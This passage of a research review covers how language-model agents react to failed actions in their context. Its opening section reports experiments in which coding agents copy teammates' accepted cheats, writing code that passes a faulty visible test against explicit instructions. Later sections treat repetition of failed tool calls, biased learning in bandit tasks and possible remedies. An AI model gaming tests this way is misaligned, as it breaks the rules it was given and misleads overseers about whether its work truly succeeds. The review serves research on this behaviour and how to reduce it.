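Agents can also copy a method while writing all the code themselves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with programming problems in which one of the visible tests expects a wrong answer, so every correct program fails it. An agent can cheat by writing code that returns the wrong answer for that input, but the instructions forbid this. Agents could open a file of their teammates' programs, usually labelled accepted or rejected. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

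Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. In the experiment where Vaid checked for copying, every cheating agent had written original code, so counting replayed programs would have missed the imitation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, which started with an empty file, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had also been empty.

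Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop agents from copying it. Most copied it even when the file marked it as rejected. Adding a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) still cheated.

A rejected cheat differs from an ordinary failure, however, because it passes the visible tests when honest code cannot. The agents could run these tests themselves, so an agent trying to pass them had a reason to use the cheat whatever its label. The examples may also not account for the whole 34%. When Vaid told lone agents only that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen any example. Some agents in the reviewer experiment might therefore have cheated even if their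 file had been empty.

The odds that an agent would copy a cheat were about 22 times as high when the file marked it as accepted, compared with when the file rejected it, reversed the acceptance or gave no label. This effect is much stronger than the one Kwon and colleagues found for the scores beside programs. Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission to break a rule, a role that a test score doesn't normally have.

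In one of Vaid's results, some agents did the opposite of what they were shown. When the file contained six honest programs that had all failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the file was empty. Those agents had seen only honest code, and they presumably cheated because the failures suggested that honest code would not pass.

How often agents copy also depends on who wrote the work they see. They copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. If models most readily copy what they might have written themselves, they should be especially likely to copy their own earlier attempts. However, presenting an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt slightly reduced copying, from 84 of 84 cases to 72.

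Models differ widely in how often they copy the cheats they are shown. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. But according to Vaid, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

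A warning that explained the problem worked better than a bare rejection, provided it came early. In a version where the file gave no verdict on the cheat, the number of cheating agents fell from 54 to 18 of 84 when an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat. In a later experiment with the same kind of warning, 20% of agents cheated when the file gave no verdict and 82% cheated when it had already accepted the cheat.

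## What recording a failed action does to its probability

Kwon and colleagues tracked a failed program in a prompt alongside nine other attempts. But an agent's log may contain only one failed action and its error message. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan separately measured the effects of the action's text and the error message.

### Separating the text from the verdict

Suppose an agent should write `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')` but adds an "s" to the tool's name, and the program replies that there is no such tool. The corrective gain $G$ compares the log-probability of the misspelled call before and after this entry:

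$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, \text{error}).$$

Here $a$ is the failed action and $C$ is the prompt before the attempt. A positive gain means the action has become less likely.

Gumaan also scored the action after a neutral acknowledgement, such as "Call recorded.", in place of the error message. This splits the change into two parts:

$$-G = \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral}) - \log \pi(a \mid C)}_{\text{surface-form term}} + \underbrace{\log \pi(a \mid C, a, \text{error}) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral})}_{\text{meaning term}}$$

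The surface-form term is the effect of having the action in the prompt, and the meaning term is the further effect of the error message. The log-probability under the neutral acknowledgement cancels when the two terms are added, so they always sum to $-G$. An imitator that ignores rewards would have a positive surface-form term and a meaning term of zero, while a reward learner with a baseline would have a negative meaning term.

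For tool calls, the surface-form term averaged 14.50 nats and the meaning term averaged 2.84. Their sum of 17.34 is close to the measured total of 17.38, and the small gap probably arises because the averages don't cover exactly the same calls. The surface form therefore accounts for 83% of the increase. The error message made the failed call slightly more likely still.

### Tool calls and program repair

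The tool calls came from a simulated office with twelve tools, including ones for files, contacts and messages. Gumaan made each failing call by altering a correct one, for example by renaming an argument or writing a date in the wrong format. Every model therefore saw the same mistakes instead of its own.

Recording a failed call made it more likely in all six models, which had 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. The gain averaged −1.03 nats per token, meaning that each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely on average. In every model, the gain was negative for at least 90% of the calls.

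Gumaan also compared four candidate actions: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The failed call's share of their total probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The correct call also became more likely, by 4.30 nats, because it shares most of its text with the failed call, but it gained far less than the failed call did.

Under greedy decoding, the models never wrote the failed call before the attempt was recorded in the context, and wrote it in an average of 19% of cases afterwards. The rate varied widely between models. The three SmolLM2 models repeated the call in 27% to 43% of cases, Qwen2.5-0.5B repeated it in 3%, and Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did.

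In the second setting, three of the models repaired short Python programs. Gumaan introduced one mistake into each correct program and recorded Python's error output. The gain was again about −1 nat per token, but this time the meaning term was slightly negative, so the error message made the models slightly less likely to repeat the program.

Gumaan attributes the change of sign to the fact that an error message for a tool call has to repeat the tool's name and the faulty argument, which adds a partial second copy of the call. Python's error output also quotes the faulty line, but one line is a small part of a program, while a tool's name and argument can be most of a call. This may be why the copying effect outweighs the warning only for tool calls. The meaning term was small in both settings, and in program repair the surface-form term was typically about 61 times as large.

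Further tests on two of the models support this explanation. Shortening the error message to a bare category or adding a hint that named the right argument had no clear effect on the probability of repeating a failed call. Quoting the failed call in the error message raised the call's log-probability by 0.71 nats. Replacing the recorded call with a different failed call lowered the original call's log-probability by 13.71 nats, so most of the increase from recording a call is specific to its text.

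The most direct test for reward learning is to change the reported outcome while keeping the action the same. Gumaan did this by replacing the error message with one reporting that the call had succeeded. On average, the call was 0.80 nats more likely after the error message than after the success message, and only the smallest model clearly showed the opposite. This is ambiguous evidence against reward learning, because an agent that has successfully looked up a contact has no reason to look it up again. In the bank task, by contrast, a correct label is worth reusing.

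### Why the size trend doesn't give a threshold

Recording a failed action raised its probability less in larger models. In the SmolLM2 family, the surface-form term fell from 21.69 nats at 135 million weights to 11.67 at 1.7 billion, while the meaning term stayed between 2.2 and 2.6. The larger models copied less but did not make better use of the error message. SmolLM2 was the only family with more than one size in the tool-call study, so this comparison rests on three models.

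A straight line fitted to all six models, with size on a logarithmic scale, reaches a gain of zero at 37.6 billion weights, but Gumaan argues against using this figure. Leaving out one model at a time moves the crossing point to between 20 and 79 billion, and even the lowest estimate is more than ten times the size of the largest model tested. Larger models might also make more use of the error message, which a line fitted to small models can't predict.

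### Illegal moves and losing moves

In games, a failed move can be either illegal or legal but bad, so the two kinds of failure can be tested separately. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, Gumaan (2026) repeated the measurements with Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Dropping a disc into a full Connect Four column, for example, is illegal. A losing move lets the opponent win immediately in Connect Four or makes a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable, and a program verified every losing move. After a losing move, the game restored the position and prompted the model for another move.

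The table compares the gains in nats per token. The first study did not include Qwen2.5-1.5B or Qwen3-1.7B.

| Model | Tool calls, gain | Games, gain | Games, surface-form term | Games, meaning term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −1.21 | −1.64 | 1.47 | 0.17 |
| SmolLM2-360M | −0.93 | −1.09 | 1.11 | −0.02 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.71 | −0.64 | −0.19 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.94 | −0.05 | −0.33 | 0.38 |
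| Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | −0.87 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.47 | −5.45 | 5.62 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | – | −1.06 | 2.04 | −0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.92 | 0.66 | −0.52 | −0.15 |

The gain averaged −1.38 nats per token over all eight models, almost entirely from the surface form. Without Qwen3-0.6B, the average would be only about −0.70. Only Qwen3-0.6B and the three SmolLM2 models had a gain clearly below zero. Llama-3.2-1B became less likely to repeat a recorded move, mainly because its surface-form term was negative.

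The models also differ in how they respond to the failure message. The message, rather than the move's text, made SmolLM2-1.7B more likely to repeat a move. For Qwen3-1.7B, the message offset nearly half of the surface-form term, far more than for the smaller Qwen3 model. Here, unlike in the tool-call study, the larger model made better use of a failure message.

The average gain was −1.61 nats per token for illegal moves and −0.39 for losing moves, though the 95% interval for losing moves includes zero. Greedy decoding chose losing moves slightly less often after the record (21%) than before it (26%). The losing moves came from only 23 positions, and their gain was clearly negative in Connect Four, at −0.84, but 0.23 in Sokoban.

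The difference between illegal and losing moves may be due to how likely the model was to choose them before the attempt, rather than to the kind of failure. Losing moves were usually more likely to begin with, and when Gumaan adjusted for this statistically, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### Likely and unlikely mistakes

Whether recording a failed move made it more or less likely depended largely on how likely it was before the attempt. Moves with a probability below 1% became more likely, by an average of 2.62 nats per token. Greedy decoding never chose these moves before the failure was recorded, but chose 22% of them afterwards. Moves with a probability above 30% became less likely, by an average of 1.68 nats per token. Greedy decoding chose 91% of these before the failure was recorded and still chose 38% of them afterwards.

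So recording failures brings the probabilities of likely and unlikely moves closer together. Across all the moves, each nat of difference in log-probability before the attempt typically shrank to 0.18 nats afterwards. If two one-token moves start 5 nats apart, one is about 150 times as likely as the other. After each one's failure has been recorded, they are typically 0.9 nats apart, and the favoured move is only about 2.5 times as likely.

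Some of this levelling would happen with any change to the prompt, because unusually high or low values tend to move back towards the average. Gumaan therefore compared different records of the same failure. A description that left out the move preserved 0.75 of each nat of difference. A record of the move with a neutral acknowledgement preserved only 0.24, nearly as little as the full failure record. Most of the levelling must come from the text of the move rather than the statement that it failed.

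The fall in a likely move's probability after a recorded failure may not show that the model learned from the failure, because a neutral acknowledgement had nearly the same levelling effect. One possible reason is that a player who has just made a move normally makes a different one next. The analysis was not part of Gumaan's original plan, so it needs repeating on new data.

In the tool-call study, recording a failed call raised its log-probability by an average of 17.38 nats, which multiplies the probability of the whole call by about 35 million. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the typical failed call must have started below one in 35 million. The models would never have made most of these calls. The gain was largest for calls to write to a protected system file, and among the smallest for slips such as giving a single name where the tool expected a list. Such slips are more plausible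 mistakes, but they also change less of the call's text.

An agent's own mistakes, by contrast, are usually actions to which it assigned a high probability. When Gumaan tested failing moves from each model's own top three choices, recording the failure raised their log-probability by an average of 1.34 nats per token. But greedy decoding chose 66% of these moves before the record and 32% after it.

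The tool-call study contains similar evidence from an agent acting freely. With the standard log, 31% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's failed calls exactly repeated an earlier one. That share rose to 80% when the program deleted each failure from the log. Greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same prompt, so the agent repeats its mistake when the record is deleted. Keeping the record led it to try something else more often.

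The constructed failures therefore show that a log can lead a model to make mistakes it would not otherwise have made. They are poor evidence of how often a model repeats its own mistakes. Recording those mistakes reduces repetition on average, but the model still repeats many of them.

### How a network copies its earlier text

Gumaan attributes the surface-form effect to a copying mechanism that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in detail in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. The first stores, with each token, information about the token before it. The second, called the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

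Suppose the log contains the misspelled `find_contacts`, and the model has just written `find_` again. An induction head can find the earlier `find_` and raise the probability of `contacts`. This can happen at every later token, which would explain why the gain per token is about the same for short tool calls and whole programs. It would also explain why the correct call gains less, since copying raises its probability where it matches the failed call but raises the probability of the mistake where the two differ.

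The order of the text may make the problem worse. This kind of language model processes each token using only the text before it, so what it stores about the failed call can't include the error message that follows. The model has to combine that stored information with the message when it writes its next action. Gumaan always placed the message after the action, so the experiments can't show whether an earlier warning would work better.

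Olsson and colleagues' best evidence comes from small models, where disabling the induction heads greatly reduced learning from the context. Their evidence for large models is mostly correlational, though larger models do have these heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tested Llama-3-8B on random text and found that about 3% of its attention heads showed clear signs of this pattern matching, some of them very strongly.

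Each time a model's context repeats a sentence, the model also becomes more likely to write it again. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues repeated a sentence up to 100 times and measured how this changed its probability. A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Each further repetition raised the average probability until it levelled off, even for sentences made of random words.

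In the small models, repeating a failed tool call in the log made the call more likely, even when an error message followed each repetition. Recording the call twice instead of once raised its log-probability by a further 3.33 nats, or about 0.2 nats per token. The five extra copies of the worst program in Kwon and colleagues' experiment had a smaller effect, about 0.07 nats per token.

Copying doesn't easily explain why likely moves became less likely in Gumaan's games, since Xu and colleagues report that repetition has a stronger effect on sentences that were likely from the start. Their model had only learned to predict text from Wikipedia, while Gumaan's had also been trained to follow instructions and were asked for a new move. Either difference could matter. Copying alone also can't explain why Llama-3.2-1B avoided moves already in its prompt.

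### Instructions not to repeat

The simplest remedy, telling the model not to repeat a failed action, did not measurably help in either the tool-call study or the games. The instruction changed the log-probability of repeating the action by 0.07 nats in the tool-call study, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.21, and by 0.03 in the games.

Gumaan's result shows only that a general instruction not to repeat failed calls was too weak to counteract the text already in the log. Gumaan relates it to research on negated instructions by Castricato and colleagues (2024) and Vrabcová and colleagues (2025). Telling a model not to mention something can make it more likely to do so, because the instruction has to name the thing. That explanation fits poorly here because the instruction referred to "a call that has already failed" without quoting it, so it didn't add another copy of the call. The instruction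 also didn't reliably make repetition more likely.

### The effect of preference training

If the effect comes from copying, it should be present before a model learns to follow instructions. Gumaan tested this with OLMo 2 1B, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. The next stage trains it on example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. A later stage uses reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

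The base model already had a gain of −0.52 nats per token, nearly all of it from the surface form. Training on example answers raised the gain by 0.10, and DPO raised it by another 0.30. That left it at −0.12, which is not clearly different from zero. The later stages changed it little.

After DPO, the model stopped copying recorded moves. The surface-form term fell from 0.49 in the base model to −0.23. But DPO did not teach the model to use the failure message. The meaning term rose from 0.03 to 0.35, so a message that the move had failed made the move more likely than a neutral acknowledgement did. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers didn't correct this either.

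It isn't clear whether the improvement comes from DPO in general or from the particular answers that OLMo's developers used. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found little benefit from ordinary DPO. They trained three small models on multiple-choice questions and tested them with three wrong answers already in the conversation. DPO raised average accuracy by less than 2 points on both logical and social reasoning. When the training prompts also contained wrong answers, accuracy rose a further 18 to 20 points on the social questions but hardly changed on the logical ones. OLMo's improvement may therefore depend more on its developers' choice of training examples than on DPO itself.

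### Larger models and models that reason

Gumaan carried out both studies alone, the first on a laptop and the second on a free online GPU, and none of the models had more than 1.7 billion weights. The second study reproduced the first's result for SmolLM2-135M on different hardware. This is a useful check on the calculations, but the reproduction used the same scoring code and test calls.

No one seems to have published a corrective gain for a frontier model or a reasoning model. The closest measurement for a larger model is from Kwon and colleagues, who tested the 9-billion-weight Qwen-3.5. Including the worst program in the prompt with its true reward raised that program's log-probability per token by about a third as much as recording a failed tool call did in Gumaan's small models. The tasks and prompts also differed, so model size may not explain the smaller increase.

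*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found no such decline with size in code models of up to 7 billion weights. Models that saw their own failed program mostly made small edits to it, and the new program resembled the old one about as closely at every size. Replacing the real feedback with a placebo barely changed the resemblance, which fits Gumaan's finding that the text of the failed attempt matters more than the feedback on it. But copying did less harm to the larger models, because their first attempts were better starting points.

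Earlier answers still influence large frontier models. Nam and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems about shapes. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the conversation included earlier wrong answers attributed to the model. In a separate test, they gave smaller models science questions with four options, along with repeated copies of a randomly chosen wrong answer. When Llama 3.1 8B got a question wrong, it chose the repeated answer 64% of the time after two copies and 77% after ten. Choosing evenly among the three wrong options would give 33%.

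Nobody told these models that the earlier answers were wrong, so the results correspond to Gumaan's surface-form term and don't show how much a warning would help. The warnings that Cheng and colleagues tested did not remove the harm. In their main tests, which included no warning, larger size reduced the harm somewhat. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B each solved about 78% of Game of 24 puzzles without a draft in the prompt. With one wrong draft, the smaller model's score fell by 37 percentage points and the larger model's by 20.

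Larger agents also get stuck in loops, and one experiment suggests that accurate reports can contribute to this. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had GPT-4o try to open a simulated lock with four moving parts, some of which block others. With accurate reports of whether each part had moved, it succeeded in 23% of trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it succeeded nearly three times as often and repeated sequences of actions less. There were only 30 trials at each level of false reports, and the experiment did not measure probabilities. False reports also make the log more varied, which might break up a repeating pattern even if the model was not copying its failures.

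## Choice tasks from psychology: unequal learning from good and bad outcomes

In Gumaan's experiments, most of the harm came from the text of the failed action, and a tool call or a program contains plenty of text for a model to copy. Psychologists study learning with much simpler choices, such as repeatedly picking one of two slot machines and seeing whether it pays. When a language model does this task, it answers with a single letter naming a machine, so there is almost no text to copy. If the model still learns less from failures than from successes, copying long strings can't be the whole explanation.

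Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, gave choice tasks to Claude 1.2, an early Anthropic model. The model seemed to learn far more from wins than from losses.

### Separate learning rates

The analysis assumes a learner that keeps an estimate $V(a)$ of what each option $a$ pays. After an outcome $r$, the learner computes the prediction error $\delta = r - V(a)$, which is the outcome minus the expectation, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the outcome:

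$$V(a) \leftarrow V(a) + \begin{cases} \alpha_+ \, \delta & \text{if } \delta > 0 \\ \alpha_- \, \delta & \text{if } \delta < 0. \end{cases}$$

The learning rate $\alpha_+$ applies to outcomes that are better than expected, and $\alpha_-$ to outcomes that are worse. When the two rates are equal, this is the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard description of learning since 1972. The learner chooses by a softmax over its estimates, with an inverse temperature that sets how reliably it picks the option with the higher estimate.

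Suppose a learner expects 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.4 for positive prediction errors and 0.2 for negative ones. A win worth 1 produces an error of 0.5 and raises the estimate to 0.7. A loss worth 0 produces an error of −0.5 and lowers the estimate only to 0.4. If this learner kept playing a machine that pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, its estimate would average about 0.67, higher than the machine's true average of 0.5.

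Researchers estimate a language model's learning rates from its choices by finding the rates and inverse temperature that make those choices most probable. Schubert and colleagues did this separately for each run, and compared learning models with one rate and with two, penalising the extra parameter.

### The casino tasks

In the first task, Claude visited four imaginary casinos 24 times each, in random order. Each casino had two machines, which paid 50 cents with a probability of 25% or 75% and otherwise paid nothing. The prompt listed every earlier play and its payout. Over 50 runs, the model with two learning rates fitted clearly better, with average rates of 0.86 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones.

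If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a learner with these rates that initially expects 0.5 from every machine raises its estimate to 0.93 after one win. It then takes eight losses in a row for that estimate to fall below 0.5, the value the learner gives a machine it has never tried. Half the machines paid 25% of the time and half paid 75%, so wins were about as common as losses overall, and the amount of information in each outcome doesn't explain the difference in learning rates.

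The second task also showed what the other machine would have paid. Claude again learned more from good surprises about the machine it had chosen, but it learned more from bad surprises about the other machine, so both results favoured the choice it had already made. A simpler model with one learning rate for outcomes that confirm the choice and another for outcomes that contradict it fitted better than a model with four separate rates. Psychologists call this pattern confirmation bias. They use "optimism bias" or "positivity bias" for the tendency to learn more from good news about one's own choice.

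In the third task, another player made half the plays in some casinos. Claude read in the prompt that "someone else played" a machine and what the payout was. For Claude's own choices, the learning rate was 0.36 for wins and 0.08 for losses. For the other player's choices, a single rate fitted better than separate rates for wins and losses, so the asymmetry seemed to disappear.

Schubert and colleagues adapted experiments by Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) and Chambon and colleagues (2020). People showed all three patterns in the original experiments, though their asymmetry was weaker than Claude's in the first task.

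Schubert and colleagues found the first task's asymmetry in seven models besides Claude 1.2, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku. It also appeared with three or four machines per casino. Among four Llama 2 models, training on human feedback widened the gap between the learning rates by about 0.21, and going from 7 to 70 billion weights narrowed it by about 0.27. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) used the same task and found a very strong optimism bias in almost all of the best-known models they tested, with Google's text-bison as the exception.

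*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral on five tasks that showed the outcomes of all the options. The models' average learning rate was 0.48 for outcomes that confirmed their choice and 0.17 for outcomes that contradicted it.

### Copying any choice or repeating one's own

The difference between Claude's own plays and another player's is a problem for the simplest imitation explanation. If Claude copied whatever letters were in its prompt, it should also have copied the other player's choices, whether they won or lost, and the fit would have shown the same asymmetry for those plays.

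The comparison has limitations, however. The other player used both machines equally often, so any copying of those plays would largely have cancelled out and been hard to detect. Under the prompt's rules, the other player's winnings also didn't count towards Claude's total, so the conditions differed in more than who made the choice. The evidence only moderately favoured a single learning rate over two, with an average posterior probability of 0.78.

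A narrower kind of imitation fits the results better, in which Claude tends to repeat its own earlier choices regardless of the outcome. It would then stay with a machine after a loss, and a fit with no term for repetition would therefore yield a low learning rate for losses.

Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, used simulated learners to show that a tendency to repeat choices (perseverance) can be mistaken for unequal learning. The learners weighed good and bad outcomes equally, but fitting their choices with a model that left out perseverance produced a false positivity bias, and a false confirmation bias in tasks with both outcomes visible. In a new experiment with 143 people per condition, both biases appeared in the usual fit and disappeared when the model included repetition over several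 past choices. After the same correction, the asymmetry remained in only one of two earlier datasets that had shown unequal learning rates.

Neither Schubert and colleagues nor Hayes and colleagues included a term for repetition in the learning models they fitted. The low learning rate for losses could therefore mean that the language models learn less from bad outcomes, that they tend to repeat their choices, or both. Hayes and colleagues point out that unequal learning rates themselves make a learner repeat its choices, which makes the two explanations hard to distinguish.

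Such repetition would still be imitation, but only of actions that the prompt attributes to the model. Vaid found a different pattern in cheating agents, which copied slightly less when the prompt presented an accepted cheat as their own.

### Whether unequal rates are a good strategy

Schubert and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may be rational. They trained small networks from scratch on two-option tasks with random win probabilities, using meta-reinforcement learning. This method adjusts a network's weights to maximise its reward across many tasks, so that it can learn a new task from its own history. With their weights frozen, the networks did better than both Claude and people, and their fitted rates showed all three patterns. Such training should produce a nearly optimal learner, so unequal rates may help in these tasks.

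Earlier simulations by Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) suggest a reason. Learning more from good outcomes helped when rewards were rare, and learning more from bad outcomes helped when rewards were common. In both cases, the bias kept the learner's estimates of the two options further apart, so the learner was less likely to leave the better option after a run of bad luck.

But Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, showed that the same fitting method finds bias in a learner that has none. A Bayesian learner that starts with no preference gives each new outcome for an option a weight of $1/(n+3)$, where $n$ is the number of outcomes already seen for that option. The first outcome gets a weight of 1/3 and the eleventh 1/13, whether they are wins or losses. When Godara fitted constant learning rates to this learner's choices, both positivity and confirmation bias appeared. A learner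 whose rate falls over time switches less often, and a fit with constant rates can reproduce this only by making the rates unequal.

Godara's analysis covers tasks that show both outcomes, but the third casino task raises a similar doubt. Another player's loss is as informative about a machine as one's own, so an ideal learner would weigh the two equally. If networks trained to be nearly ideal seem biased only about their own choices, the bias may come from the model fitting rather than from how the networks weigh outcomes. In that case, Claude's resemblance to them is weak evidence that Claude's asymmetry is useful.

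Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process could produce the learning rates they fitted. They propose disabling the parts of a network that respond to bad surprises and checking whether its optimism increases.

### Evidence from newer models

Some models rarely switch options after a loss, which can be seen in their choices without fitting a learning rate. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose 100 times between planets X and Y in search of gold. When each planet had gold 25% of the time, people split their choices about evenly. At the least random sampling setting, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after only 3% of their losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of runs, each model chose one planet 80 or more times.

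Staying with one planet lost no reward here because the planets were equally good, but a model that hardly tried the other planet couldn't know that. At the same setting, when X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, the models chose X in at least 95% of trials. But they almost always started with X, so this may not reflect good learning.

Wang and colleagues fitted a single learning rate to wins and losses together, so their study can't show whether the rates differ. It does suggest that something besides learned value keeps the models choosing the same planet. At the highest inverse temperature their fit allowed, 5, a learner that values one planet at 0.25 and the other at 0 would choose the first only about 78% of the time, far less consistently than the models did. A tendency to repeat choices would explain the extra consistency, and Wang and colleagues propose adding one to the fit.

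Other recent results show newer models responding well to bad outcomes. In the Iowa Gambling Task, some decks of cards offer tempting wins but lose money in the long run. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that Claude and Gemini shifted towards the good decks more than twice as fast as people did. The task is famous, so the models may have known from training which kind of deck to avoid. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) finds that agents' repeated choices depend strongly on recent outcomes, which is hard to explain by a fixed habit of repeating earlier choices.

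Models sometimes give more weight to bad news than to good. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), models estimated a patient's risk as new evidence arrived. Strong evidence that the patient was getting worse moved the estimates by about 20 percentage points more than equally strong evidence of improvement. This doesn't contradict the casino findings, because the models made no choices of their own and received no rewards, and a doctor may have good reason to be this cautious.

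The direction of the asymmetry may also depend on who trained the model. *OptimismBench* (2026) asked 16 models for the probabilities of good and bad events. Fourteen leaned towards good outcomes, and only Anthropic's frontier models towards bad ones. These are forecasts, not learning rates, but they are a reason not to assume that Claude 1.2's result holds for its successors.

Reasoning before answering may also reduce confirmation bias. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence weakens it, and found a significant bias towards keeping the conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Qwen3-32B showed almost no bias on one type of reasoning when it reasoned at length. In the casino tasks, by contrast, Claude had to name a machine immediately.

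### Never trying the alternatives

A model can also seem not to learn from failure because no other option looks better. Suppose an agent presses each of five buttons once, and only the blue one gives a reward. From then on, the agent presses whichever button has the highest average reward. Each failure lowers blue's average, but never to 0, where the other four averages stay. The agent will therefore press blue forever, even if blue fails nine times in ten.

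This agent is greedy, meaning it always takes the option that looks best so far and never explores. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) found similar behaviour in GPT-4. One of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others 40% of the time. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button again after the early rounds in more than 60% of 20 runs, each 500 rounds long. Some other combinations of model and prompt failed differently, with the model pressing all the buttons about equally often throughout.

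Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when the prompt included a hint to explore, asked for written reasoning, and replaced the raw history with a table of each button's average reward. The same prompt with the raw history failed, so the format of the history mattered as well as the hint.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* distinguishes greed from copying. When Gemma 2 models reasoned before choosing among ten buttons over 50 rounds, those with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried only 65% of the buttons on average, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about a quarter.

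The researchers tested for copying by writing histories of random button presses and then repeating the last press up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its rewards were poor, so it behaved as if it were copying the history and ignoring the rewards. The largest model chose the most frequent button 14% of the time. It mostly chose the button that had given the best rewards, without looking for better ones elsewhere.

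When a program made the models try every button at the start, the largest model did nearly as well as a standard algorithm that balances exploration and reward. It could evidently use a record of good and bad outcomes once the record covered every button. When the researchers asked this model to work out the algorithm's recommendation before each press, it identified the right button 87% of the time. Yet after a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of those it had already tried.

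Greedy choice can therefore explain why a capable model stays with a mediocre option through many failures. It can't explain the smallest model's choices, because a greedy agent would have switched from a frequent button with low rewards to a better one in its history. Reinforcement learning on that model's weights reduced its copying of the most frequent button. When the history contained at most ten repetitions, that button's share of choices fell from 70% to 35%, but it stayed high after many repetitions.

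## Failures rewritten as descriptions, lessons and rules

A program could replace the text of a model's failures in its prompt with a statement of what went wrong. If the model repeats its failures because their text is in the prompt, as the imitation explanation holds, it should then repeat them less. The explanation doesn't imply that the model would do better at the task, because the model would still have to find the right answer.

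### Descriptions that leave out the failed action

The program that executes an agent's tool calls can identify the type of each error it reports, so it can describe the failure without a language model. In the simulated office, Gumaan replaced each failed call and its error message with a short note of this kind. For example, one note describes attempt 1, a call to `create_event`, as a failure caused by a badly formatted argument and marks the call as not repeatable.

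The note cut the increase in the failed call's log-probability by 76%, from 17.38 nats to about 4.1. Greedy decoding then reproduced the failed call in fewer than 1% of cases, compared with 19% after the usual record.

All of this improvement came from leaving out the failed call, as the imitation explanation predicts, and none came from the diagnosis in the note. When Gumaan gave two of the models a note stating only that attempt 1 had failed, the failed call ended up about as likely as before the attempt. The fuller note left it 2.2 nats more likely in one model and 2.9 nats in the other. The diagnosis may even encourage the same call a little, since it names the tool. But the test measured only repetition, and a model probably needs the diagnosis to write a correct call.

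In program repair, the description made the models less likely to write the failed program than they had been before the attempt, so they do seem to have made some use of the fact that it had failed.

### Remedies for an agent acting freely

Gumaan had constructed the mistakes used in those measurements. To test the effect of an agent's own mistakes, he had Qwen2.5-0.5B work on 24 office tasks, using greedy decoding and up to six actions per task. He compared the usual log with five alternatives.

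One of them is a decoder ban, which prevents the model from writing a call that has already failed. The ban blocks only the last token of the failed call, and only if the model has written all the tokens before it. Blocking the first token would also rule out the corrected call, which usually starts with the same token.

| What follows a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop |
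|---|---|---|---|
| Usual log | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Usual log, instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description in place of the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Call deleted (clean retry) | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Usual log, decoder ban | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and decoder ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |

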